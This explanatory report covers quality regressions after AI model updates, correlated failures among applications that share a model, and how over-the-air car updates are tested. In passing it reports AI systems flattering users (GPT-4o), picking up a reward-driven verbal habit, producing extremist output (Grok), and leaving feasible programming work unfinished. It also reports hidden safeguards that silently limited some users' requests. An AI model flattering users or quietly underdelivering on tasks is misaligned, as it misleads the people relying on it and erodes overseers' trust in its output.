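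Anthropic did not say how many users the three changes affected. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* cites a company statement that the faults were in software Claude Code shares with the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. If the software firm had built its coding tool with this kit, the tool might have had some of the same faults even though the direct API was working properly.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes some outside evidence for this case, an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both findings fit Anthropic's explanation, though that explanation does not confirm everything she reported. InfoQ also repeats a user's claim that the instruction to be brief stayed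 in the prompt after 20 April. However, the phrases the user quotes do not include the word limits that Anthropic removed, so they may come from other instructions.

### Which tests would have helped?

The table counts time from the start of each rollout.

| Fault | What release tests showed | What brought it to light | Time to reversal | Published exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | Good scores, a popular trial, some uneasy testers | User feedback and internal monitoring | 4 days to start, about 5 to finish | None |
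| Claude: misrouting | No clear decline | Complaints | 30 days to first fix, 44 to last platform | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Claude: corrupted output | No clear decline | Investigation after complaints | 8 days | None |
| Claude: compiler bug | No clear decline | Investigation and complaints | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | None |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | Complaints | 34 days | None |
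| Claude Code: lost reasoning | No fault | Complaints | 15 days | None |
| Claude Code: word limits | No regression | Broader tests after complaints | 4 days | None |

Better release tests would probably have caught three of these faults. OpenAI already knew of the risk of sycophancy and could have measured it before April 2025. Scanning answers to English questions for Thai or Chinese characters is simple, and Anthropic has since added a check of this kind. When Anthropic first ran the broader tests, the word limits failed one of them.

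The lost reasoning is a less certain case. A test that left a session idle for an hour and then continued it for several turns would have exposed the bug, at least on a computer where the display change didn't hide it, but someone would have had to think of trying that combination.

The misrouting appeared only under real traffic, because its size depended on how Anthropic was distributing customers' requests at the time. The compiler bug occurred only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together, so a test had to reproduce those conditions to catch it. Continuous checks on the live service are a more promising way to find both problems than longer testing before release. Another accuracy test would have added little in the case of the lower reasoning default, since Anthropic already knew about the loss of accuracy and had misjudged how much users would mind.

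### Reforms and repeat failures

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers and to let volunteers try some updates before release. It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

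OpenAI has not always kept that last promise in its release notes. On 5 May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the default for all ChatGPT users. The entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* lists better accuracy, tighter answers and fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, but no weaknesses. Asking fewer questions is the change that broke the clinic's intake assistant in the running example. Paying users could keep the previous model for three months, which gave them time to compare the two.

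A new test for sycophancy also does little to detect other odd habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company had trained the model to adopt a "Nerdy" personality if users chose it, and had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors about creatures. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", or 78 times as many per reply as the rest. During training, however, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in replies without the Nerdy instructions. No evaluation had flagged the habit, but users and staff noticed it. Staff could then search for the word, which is much easier than searching for an omission such as a missing question about head injuries.

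GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the habit persisted in that model. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the Codex prompt telling it not to talk about goblins.

Anthropic's 2025 reforms mostly concerned its serving software. The company developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run them continuously on the live service. It also planned tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. In March 2026, complaints were again hard to tell from normal variation, and Anthropic's tests again failed to reproduce the problem at first. But the company could immediately rule out the API and the serving software. The new tests may have helped with that, though Anthropic does not say so.

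Anthropic's reforms in 2026 were aimed at Claude Code. The company now intends to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt. It will use a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less intelligent. More of its staff will also use the public version of Claude Code. OpenAI had already moved all its employees to the public version of Codex, its coding tool, in October 2025, after a similar wave of complaints.

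At xAI, new controls did not prevent a second failure two months later. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt and responded with constant monitoring and stricter control over who could edit the prompt, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. In July, an update to other code brought old instructions back into use, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Controls on editing the current prompt would not stop such an update. It was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

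### How typical are these cases?

The evidence for all three main cases comes largely from the companies' own reports. Outsiders can sometimes confirm symptoms, as Laurenzo did, but they cannot check the traffic figures or the motives. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money and gave shorter waits as an excuse, and nothing published settles whether that is true.

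Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. In June, it applied hidden safeguards to some requests about developing advanced language models for the first two days after it launched Claude Fable 5. The Russian technology site iXBT describes these safeguards in *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). Users got no warning, and Anthropic did not pass their requests to another model, as its usual safeguards might. The company estimates that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. It has since called the secrecy a mistake and now shows a message when it blocks a request. Anthropic distinguishes limiting particular capabilities from deliberately making users' work worse, but an affected customer could not have told which was happening.

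Published failures are also a selected sample, so they cannot show how often release tests miss a fault. Faults that tests catch get less attention. For example, Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6% to 13% of sessions, compared with 4% for the older Fable 5.1. The company reported this in the model's system card, and further tests showed that changes to the instructions and surrounding software could make the problem less frequent.

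In October 2025, OpenAI assigned a team to investigate the complaints about Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported no single large cause. The team found slightly worse results on some older hardware and removed that hardware. It also found a bug that made replies switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. A growing share of sessions used compaction, in which Codex summarises a conversation that has nearly filled its memory and continues from the summary. Performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Complaints can therefore increase partly because people are using a product differently.

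But a regression from the 1 October release remained. It changed the environment in which Codex ran other programs, gave no obvious error message and appeared only on some users' machines. An outside developer reported the regression and its cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after it shipped, according to Fitch's timeline in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*.

Later admissions have been less detailed. In July 2026, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a new workspace called ChatGPT Work, one of its managers admitted that some customers' existing multi-agent workflows had regressed. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports the admission but not the cause or the number of users affected.

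Google's clearest comparable report from 2026 concerns an outage. On 27 February, a configuration change to a safety filter used by all Gemini models caused errors in several Google Cloud products for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026). The shared filter spread the fault quickly, but customers' software could at least detect the errors. Complaints about worse answers are harder to assess. Walker's *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (2026) reported a poll of more than 1,200 readers of the website Android Authority, in which over 60% said that Gemini had got worse in recent months. People annoyed with Gemini were probably more likely to vote, and a poll cannot identify which update, if any, was responsible.

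The three main cases mostly involve chat and coding products, whose users can see when something is wrong and often complain in public. A user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious to a person working with the model, but in an automated process it may go unnoticed until several tasks later. The clinic is closer to the automated process. A patient who is never asked about a fall doesn't know that last month's version would have asked, and the nurse sees only a summary that looks complete.

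## When do applications that share a model fail together?

Applications that share a model are most likely to fail together when they rely on the same behaviour and receive a change at about the same time. Two clinics' intake assistants are more likely to meet both conditions than a clinic's intake assistant and a bank's complaint sorter. Using a different provider removes only part of the risk, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

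### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose 100 clinics run intake assistants on one model, and each update has a 1% chance of breaking any given assistant. An update then breaks one assistant on average, whether or not the failures are related. Correlation changes the spread around that average. For N applications with failure probability p and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the number that fail is

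Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Each application contributes p(1 − p) to the variance by itself, plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 others. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the number failing | Chance that a second clinic's assistant fails if the first one has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 2% |
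| 0.1 | 3.3 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | about 50% |
| 1 | 9.9 | 100% |

With perfect correlation, 99 updates in 100 break nothing and the other one breaks every assistant. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a clinic's assistant is eleven times as likely to fail if another clinic's assistant has failed. Weak correlations matter more in larger groups because the formula multiplies the correlation by N − 1. With 1,000 clinics, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4.

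The formula gives the size of the spread but not the shape of the distribution. A correlation of 0.1 could come from frequent clusters of a few failures or from a rare failure of everything. Safety engineers often use the beta-factor model, which assumes a simple shape, to estimate how much a second pump or a third sensor helps. In this model, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that disables all the components at once, and the rest are independent.

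If β is 0.1 and p is 1%, the common cause occurs in one update out of 1,000 and breaks all 100 assistants. In the other updates, each assistant has a 0.9% chance of failing independently. When failures are this rare, β is almost equal to ρ.

The model also shows why adding backups soon stops helping. The chance that k components all fail is about

βp + [(1 − β)p]^k

If three assistants each have a 1% chance of failing after an update and fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million updates. If a tenth of each assistant's failures come from a common cause (β = 0.1), all three will fail together about once in 1,000 updates. Adding a fourth assistant barely changes this figure, because the common cause disables that one too, but halving β would halve the risk.

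An update to a language model is rarely so all-or-nothing. It may break most intake assistants without affecting complaint sorters, so β has to be estimated separately for each group of similar applications. It may also raise every assistant's error rate from 2% to 4% without making any of them useless. The beta-factor model is therefore better for explaining how a common cause defeats backups than for predicting the next update's effects.

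### Harm that grows faster than the number of failures

If every broken assistant does the same amount of harm, correlation has no effect on the average harm. A hundred failures in one update and none in the next 99 do the same total harm as one failure in each of the 100 updates. Correlation matters more when the hundredth failure in an update does more harm than the first.

Suppose the 100 clinics all send patients to the same telephone service when an assistant fails, and the service can cover ten clinics at once. If failures are independent, the chance that an update breaks more than ten assistants is below one in 100 million. If β is 0.1, the chance is about one in 1,000. When that happens, patients at all 100 clinics compete for lines meant for ten. Each clinic may have tested the service and found that it worked, because the other 99 clinics did not need it at the time.

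If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, average harm is about 50 times as large under perfect correlation as under independence. The average square is the variance plus the square of the mean. This average equals 1.99 for independent failures and 100 for perfectly correlated ones.

One advantage of simultaneous failure is that the provider is more likely to recognise a fault when 100 clinics complain in a week than when only one does. It can then repair all the assistants with one change. But the clinics will complain only if somebody there notices the missing question.

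### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

The best-known example of a single update disabling many organisations comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon program. The file made Falcon read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the fault hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But many of the affected devices belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so airlines cancelled flights and hospitals cancelled appointments in many countries on the same day.

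Customers could choose to run an older version of the Falcon program, much as the clinic pins a snapshot, but CrowdStrike sent this kind of file to everyone regardless of that choice. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed needed manual repair. Computers running macOS or Linux kept working.

A model provider can undo a mistake more easily than a software vendor whose update crashes customers' computers, because the model runs on the provider's own servers and the customers' machines need no repair. But the provider's mistakes are harder to detect. Airline staff notice when a computer crashes, while a patient summary that omits a head injury looks like any other summary.

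The known model failures are less well documented from the customers' side. When Anthropic described its August 2025 serving faults, for example, it did not report which businesses' products failed or what happened to the people using them. Such accounts show that a common cause reached several customers, but not how much harm unrelated companies suffered together.

### Does sharing a model cause shared failure?

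Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that everyone has planted. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against concluding from a quick analogy with farming that algorithmic monoculture is bad. Researchers need to measure whether shared parts lead to shared failures.

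Most of the measurements cover whether every system fails the same person, not whether the systems fail on the same date. For example, a patient might try a second clinic's app, and it misses her head injury too. In their 2022 tests, Bommasani and colleagues divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, both should fail the same 1%. If both actually fail the same 3%, the ratio is 3.

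In one set of tests on photographs of celebrities, one system had to detect earrings and another had to detect necklaces. The researchers built some pairs of systems on CLIP, a foundation model for images, and trained other pairs from scratch. The pairs trained from scratch failed on the same people most often, although the researchers had expected more shared failures from the pairs built on CLIP. They think the systems trained from scratch picked up the same quirks because they were trained only on the celebrity photographs, while CLIP had been trained on a much wider range of images.

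Among the systems that used CLIP, those that kept its weights unchanged and added a simple classifier shared more failures than those that retrained the weights. The same was true in tests of RoBERTa, a language model, on four text classification tasks. Those tasks used texts from different people, so the tests compared men and women as groups, not individuals.

The clinics and the bank prompt the provider's model and do not retrain its weights. This is closer to the case where the weights are left unchanged, which suggests that their failures would be at the more correlated end of the range. However, the study did not test prompting, and both of its foundation models are far smaller and older than those in use today.

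Another experiment came closer to imitating an update. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who work for insurers, fine-tuned each of eight image models for the same four tasks, such as recognising clothes or sorting satellite photographs, and compared the average error rates. A base model that did better on one task tended to do better on the others, so replacing the base model tended to raise or lower the error rates together. Language models gave a similar result for two kinds of financial text and for emotions in tweets, but error rates on sorting news by topic were less closely correlated with those on the other three tasks.

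This supports the idea that dissimilar applications are less likely to get worse together, but it is weaker evidence about failure than the paper's warning of "cascading failures" implies. Each correlation is calculated from only eight base models. It also compares averages, so it does not show that two applications fail at the same time or on the same input. A base model that improves performance on every task would produce the same correlation, even though the applications' users would benefit.

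### The same applicants, rejected everywhere

The largest study of a monoculture in actual use, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined records of 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like a group of at least 50 of the employer's current employees.

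Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. Among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications to the average position. At that rate, independent decisions would reject about 3% of people from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten. The actual rate of total rejection was also higher than the researchers' own baseline, which allows for differences between positions, for every number of applications.

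The researchers also asked the vendor to run 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but people usually apply to a limited range of jobs. When the researchers simulated applications to related positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

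For comparison, an earlier study sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was very close to what independent decisions would produce. Those companies used a mixture of human judgement and different software, which is consistent with the single vendor being the cause of the difference. But the two datasets also cover different kinds of jobs and different countries, so the comparison can't isolate the vendor's effect.

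Three features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about foundation models. The vendor's models were narrow systems that scored games, and most employers had their own model. The vendor reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so the models shared inputs as well as a vendor. The study also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so a rejection from every position was not necessarily a mistake.

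Each employer may still have good reason to use the shared system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) analyses a simple model in which firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate according to either their own ranking or a more accurate one that a single vendor sells to everybody. The vendor's ranking can be the better choice for each firm but leave the firms worse off as a group, because they lose the variety of separate judgements. Clinics face a similar problem, since the best available model may be the right choice for each of them, and no clinic can see how many others have chosen the same one.

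### Do different providers fail independently?

If every clinic used a different provider, no single update could reach them all. The clinics might still miss the same patients, though, if the providers' models were similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

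| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more with one another, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A clinic that picks the two best models may therefore get less variety than one that picks two mediocre ones, although the best models will make fewer mistakes.

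These percentages describe what happens when two models are both wrong, not how often that happens. Whether the models give the same wrong answer matters most to a developer who lets several models vote. If the bank sends a letter to three models and two of them choose the same wrong department, the wrong answer wins.

In another test, Kim and colleagues had language models rank real CVs for the same job description, with each simulated firm interviewing the top quarter. When 20 firms each chose a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, so even firms that assessed applicants independently would probably have left more than 0.3% without an interview.

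Some published error correlations overstate how far models share particular mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper describes the three as "a single oracle with noise". But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which inflates the correlation. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge or training.

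### Hard questions or shared flaws

Two unrelated models can also fail on the same questions because some questions are hard. Suppose half of patients' messages describe symptoms clearly and half do not. Each model misreads 2% of the clear messages and 18% of the unclear ones, or 10% overall. If their errors were independent across all messages, both would misread 1% of them. They actually both misread 1.64%, because their mistakes are concentrated in the unclear messages.

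*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data from both leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Taken alone, this result suggests that earlier studies had mistaken the effect of hard questions for a monoculture.

But the statistical model has to estimate each question's difficulty from the language models' answers. If all the language models share a weakness, they get the same questions wrong, and the analysis classes those questions as hard. To show this, the researchers analysed OpenAI's models by themselves and found almost no excess correlation, although these models probably share much of their design and training. As they added other companies' models to the data, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared.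 They conclude that the Helm results could mean either that there is no monoculture or that the models are too alike for the method to detect one.

Applications fail together partly because some inputs are hard, but difficulty does not explain all shared failures. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin. On the images that both doctors judged correctly, the models failed together no more often than they would if their errors were independent. Their shared failures were on images that the doctors also found hard, and the two doctors' judgements were even more alike than the models' were. In the same study, however, commercial systems for reading facial expressions all failed on some pictures that human labellers found easy.

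The best remedy depends on why both apps missed the patient's injury. If her message was unclear, a second provider's model will probably misread it too, and a follow-up question would help more. If the first provider's training caused the mistake, a second provider's model may well get it right.

### An older experiment with people

In the 1980s, software engineers debated whether programs written by different people would fail together. Some proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the results go to a vote. Proponents expected reliability to rise steeply with the number of teams, provided the programs failed independently.

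Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. In one million tests, six programs never failed and the other 21 each succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while their individual failure rates imply about 126 such tests if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

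Several students independently made the same mistake in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. These students forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults involved at least two programs. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to their objections.

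Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They had 23 models from several companies each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. In a million tests, programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Failures overlapped even when the programs were written in different languages by agents from different companies. Many came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

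Voting still cut failures to about a third. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once, so shared faults removed most of the method's theoretical advantage.

A vague prompt shared by many clinics is similar to the ambiguous specification. If fifty clinics copy a prompt from the same template, and it is vague about when to stop asking questions, they have that instruction in common as well as the model. Clinics that switch to another provider keep the prompt, so they may still fail together.

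### Old errors and new faults

Nearly all of this evidence concerns standing errors, which the models made whenever researchers tested them. Models from different providers can share these errors partly because they are trained on much of the same public text, and what is rare in one company's data is likely to be rare in another's.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes shared failures among models that learn from a single set of data. If a model's mistake depends on chance events during training, training it again on the same data may correct the mistake. But if the data contain no examples of a certain group, every model trained on them may fail that group. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the group, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no members, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. Only more data reduces this risk.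 For example, if the data contain no messages in Somali, patients who write in Somali could get poor service from every provider whose model was trained on them.

When one provider's update introduces a fault, the fault comes from that company's new training data, rewards or serving software. The update doesn't change a rival's model, so the clinic's second model would still ask about the head injury, even if it shared many of the first model's older weaknesses.

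Little evidence bears directly on this question. Cacioli also checked whether the same questions changed in both of the small-model updates described in an earlier section. Across the 431 comparable questions, changes in the Llama pair and the Qwen pair correlated at only 0.11. The two updates mostly broke different questions. New faults may therefore be more independent than old ones, but this evidence comes from only two pairs, and no comparable figure exists for the large commercial models that clinics and banks use.

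The study by Toups and colleagues adds a second hint, from older and narrower commercial services. It followed systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon from 2020 to 2022 on 11 datasets of speech, images and text. In one case, Amazon's service for classifying texts as positive or negative got 303 more answers right out of 12,000 after a year. The published percentages imply that it corrected about 670 answers but got about 370 wrong that it had previously got right. Google and Baidu both also got 78 of those 370 texts wrong, so for roughly four in five, at least one of them still had the right answer.

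The same case is discouraging for people whom every system already fails. Amazon's service corrected 78 texts that both rivals got wrong, but it also began to misclassify 78 others that both rivals got wrong. Across all the improvements in the study, most corrections were to items that at least one other system already got right. Only 10% were to items that both other systems got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the possible corrections.

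A second provider is therefore more useful for detecting a new fault than for correcting an old one. Suppose the clinic sends a sample of first messages to two companies' models and compares what each would do next. If the models normally disagree on 5% of messages and the figure jumps to 20% in a week, one of them has probably changed, and a nurse can review the cases to see which. The comparison can't reveal a kind of message that both models have always misread, because they agree on it.

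The clinic would pay for the extra requests and have to maintain two prompts. It would also need to check that the second product does not run on the first company's model, or in the same data centre if it wants protection from outages. Updates to the backup would bring new faults too. But if each provider has a 1% chance of breaking the assistant in a given month, and the two are independent, both failures will happen in the same month about once every 800 years.

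That calculation fails if providers make the same change for the same reason. OpenAI listed fewer unnecessary follow-up questions as an improvement in GPT-5.5 Instant. Other companies' users may also dislike such questions, and a rival that cuts back on them could remove the question about head injuries in its next update. The two changes would probably arrive weeks or months apart, so a clinic that notices the first would have time to test for the second.

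## How is an over-the-air vehicle update tested?

A carmaker tests an over-the-air (wireless) update by working out which parts of the car it could affect and retesting them. This works only if the carmaker identifies every part the update could affect. In 2025, a fix for faulty rear cameras put some Volvos at risk of losing their brakes, and new software for the mobile connection in some Jeeps could cut drive power while the car was moving.

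### One change to automatic braking

Suppose a carmaker wants its automatic emergency brake to react sooner to pedestrians at night. The engineers first write a requirement that the car can clearly pass or fail. For example, at any speed from 20 to 60 km/h on a dry road, it must stop before it reaches an adult standing 25 metres ahead. A car travelling at speed v that reacts after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

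d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 9 metres per second squared, stops in 14.9 metres. If the new software takes a tenth of a second longer to recognise a pedestrian, the car travels 1.4 metres further before stopping, which engineers can measure on a track.

The engineers then list the components that the change touches and those that depend on them. The new software interprets camera images. Lane keeping may use the same images and chip, so it goes on the list, as does the brake controller that carries out the command. The electric windows use neither, so they are not listed. In the impact analysis, the engineers work out what could go wrong in each listed component and use that to choose the tests.

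Simulation usually comes first because it costs little to run. Engineers can replay recorded drives through the new software and vary a pedestrian's speed or clothing thousands of times. They can also connect the real control unit to simulated sensors, which exposes timing faults that a pure simulation may miss. On a test track, they use pedestrian dummies to check that the complete car stops.

Track testing is poorly suited to finding needless braking, which might happen once in 100,000 km. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, engineers need about 300,000 km of driving without a case. Recorded drives can supply much of this distance, and a staged rollout supplies more. If the carmaker sends the update to 5,000 cars that each travel 40 km a day, the fleet would cover 200,000 km daily and brake needlessly about twice a day at that rate. But a staged rollout is much less useful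 for finding failures to brake, because few of those 5,000 drivers will have an emergency in the first week.

### What UN Regulation 156 requires

In the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the carmaker can sell it. The UN's Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, extends this approval regime to software updates. The carmaker must have a process for identifying how the updated system interacts with the vehicle's other systems. It must assess whether the update affects any approved system or anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely, and whether the existing test results still cover the changed vehicle. For every update, it must record the purpose, the systems that may change, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

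The regulation leaves the choice of tests to the carmaker. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, officials mainly examine the carmaker's procedures through audits and interviews. A carmaker that passes gets a certificate for up to three years, which the authority can withdraw. If an update changes an approved system, as the braking update may, the carmaker goes back to the authority, which can accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for a further test report. An update that changes nothing covered by an approval can reach cars without any official reviewing it.

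In the EU, the rules have applied since July 2022 to newly approved vehicle types whose makers use updates to change approved characteristics after registration. Since July 2026 they have also applied to new complete vehicles of older types if their makers do this.

The international standard ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023), covers similar topics in more detail. It sets requirements for the carmaker as an organisation and for each update project, including how to assemble and deploy the update. According to ISO's summary, it excludes the development of the vehicle functions themselves and does not prescribe particular technologies. A carmaker could therefore follow both documents and still choose too few braking tests.

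### How an inspector identifies the software

Under Regulation 156, an identifier called an RXSWIN links software to an approval. The X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation. In an example from UL, a testing company, the identifier for steering, which Regulation 79 covers, would begin with RX79 and continue with the carmaker's number for that version. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port. The carmaker also keeps a register of the software versions each identifier covers, along with checksums, which are short values calculated from the software files and used to check whether anyone has altered them.

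The RXSWIN has to change only when a software change leads to a new or extended approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may have slightly different software. Coverage is also incomplete. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a new series of amendments to Regulation 156 in November 2025, according to *UN R156*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. According to a later GlobalAutoRegs summary, the amendments require an RXSWIN for each approval the carmaker assesses when updating registered vehicles, unless the carmaker plans no updates for that system. A May 2026 proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would add software identification provisions to 13 regulations, including the one on automatic emergency braking.

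Regulation 156 also requires vehicles to be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. This protects a driver whose car loses its connection during installation, but it may not help if a faulty update installs correctly.

### Self-certification and recall in the US

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and they don't need government approval before selling or updating a car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards. If the carmaker or NHTSA finds a safety defect or a breach of a standard, the carmaker has to recall the vehicles, which means reporting the problem, telling owners and repairing it free of charge. The repair for a software fault may be another over-the-air update.

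This system lets a carmaker release a repair as soon as it finishes its own tests, but it relies heavily on the carmaker's judgement before release. It also produces unusually good public records, because carmakers must file a report on each recall that counts the vehicles, describes the fault and gives a chronology. The explanations in these reports are the carmakers' own.

### Conditions that a tester can list

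A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to work, such as types of road, speeds and weather. An emergency braking system has a similar, shorter list. With such a list, testers know what they must cover. If the braking update has to work at nine speeds, for three kinds of road user, in daylight and darkness, and on dry and wet roads, there are 9 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. The engineers can test all of them, and anyone reviewing the results can see any they left out. If snow is outside the stated conditions, the engineers test whether the system switches off or warns the driver, rather than how well it brakes.

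Testing every combination soon becomes unmanageable as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations. Fifteen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values at least once, but they can miss a fault that occurs only when three or four conditions combine.

A company can also shrink the domain when it finds a fault it cannot repair immediately. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict its cars when and where such floods were more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the permanent repair when it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) with NHTSA.

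### Four updates that went wrong

The table gives the number of vehicles in each US recall.

| Update | Vehicles | First sign of the fault | First repair or stopgap | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Full Self-Driving beta | 11,728 | 24 October 2021 | 24 October 2021 | None |
| Volvo, brake software | 11,469 | 13 May 2025 | 12 June 2025, a warning to owners | 3, no injuries |
| Jeep Wrangler 4xe, mobile connection | 24,238 | 10 October 2025 | By 17 October 2025 | None |
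| Tesla, rear camera | 218,868 | 10 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 | None |

Tesla released a beta update late on a Saturday to a limited group of early users. By the next morning, drivers were reporting collision warnings and emergency braking with nothing in the way. When a car woke from certain standby modes, two of its chips could stop communicating with each other, and its neural networks then ran unevenly and misestimated the speed of other vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it, and switched off emergency braking or restored older software on the others. It had a tested repair by Monday morning. Releasing the update to a small group limited the number of cars affected, but some cars temporarily had no emergency braking.

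The Volvo fault took much longer to find. The company released the brake software on 25 April 2025 and received the first complaint 18 days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025). According to Volvo's amended report to NHTSA, it took another 29 days to reproduce the fault. Volvo began releasing a repair on 16 June. A car could lose its brakes after coasting downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds with no pedal pressed, in a mode that uses the electric motor to slow the car. A test has to combine all of these conditions to expose the fault, so an ordinary braking test, which lasts only seconds, would miss it.

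NHTSA traces the defect to the over-the-air update issued for the earlier rear-camera recall, but electrive's *Loss of brake function* (2025) reported that only dealers had installed the faulty version. Either way, Volvo had to replace software on thousands of cars, and about 1,000 still lacked the repair on 15 July.

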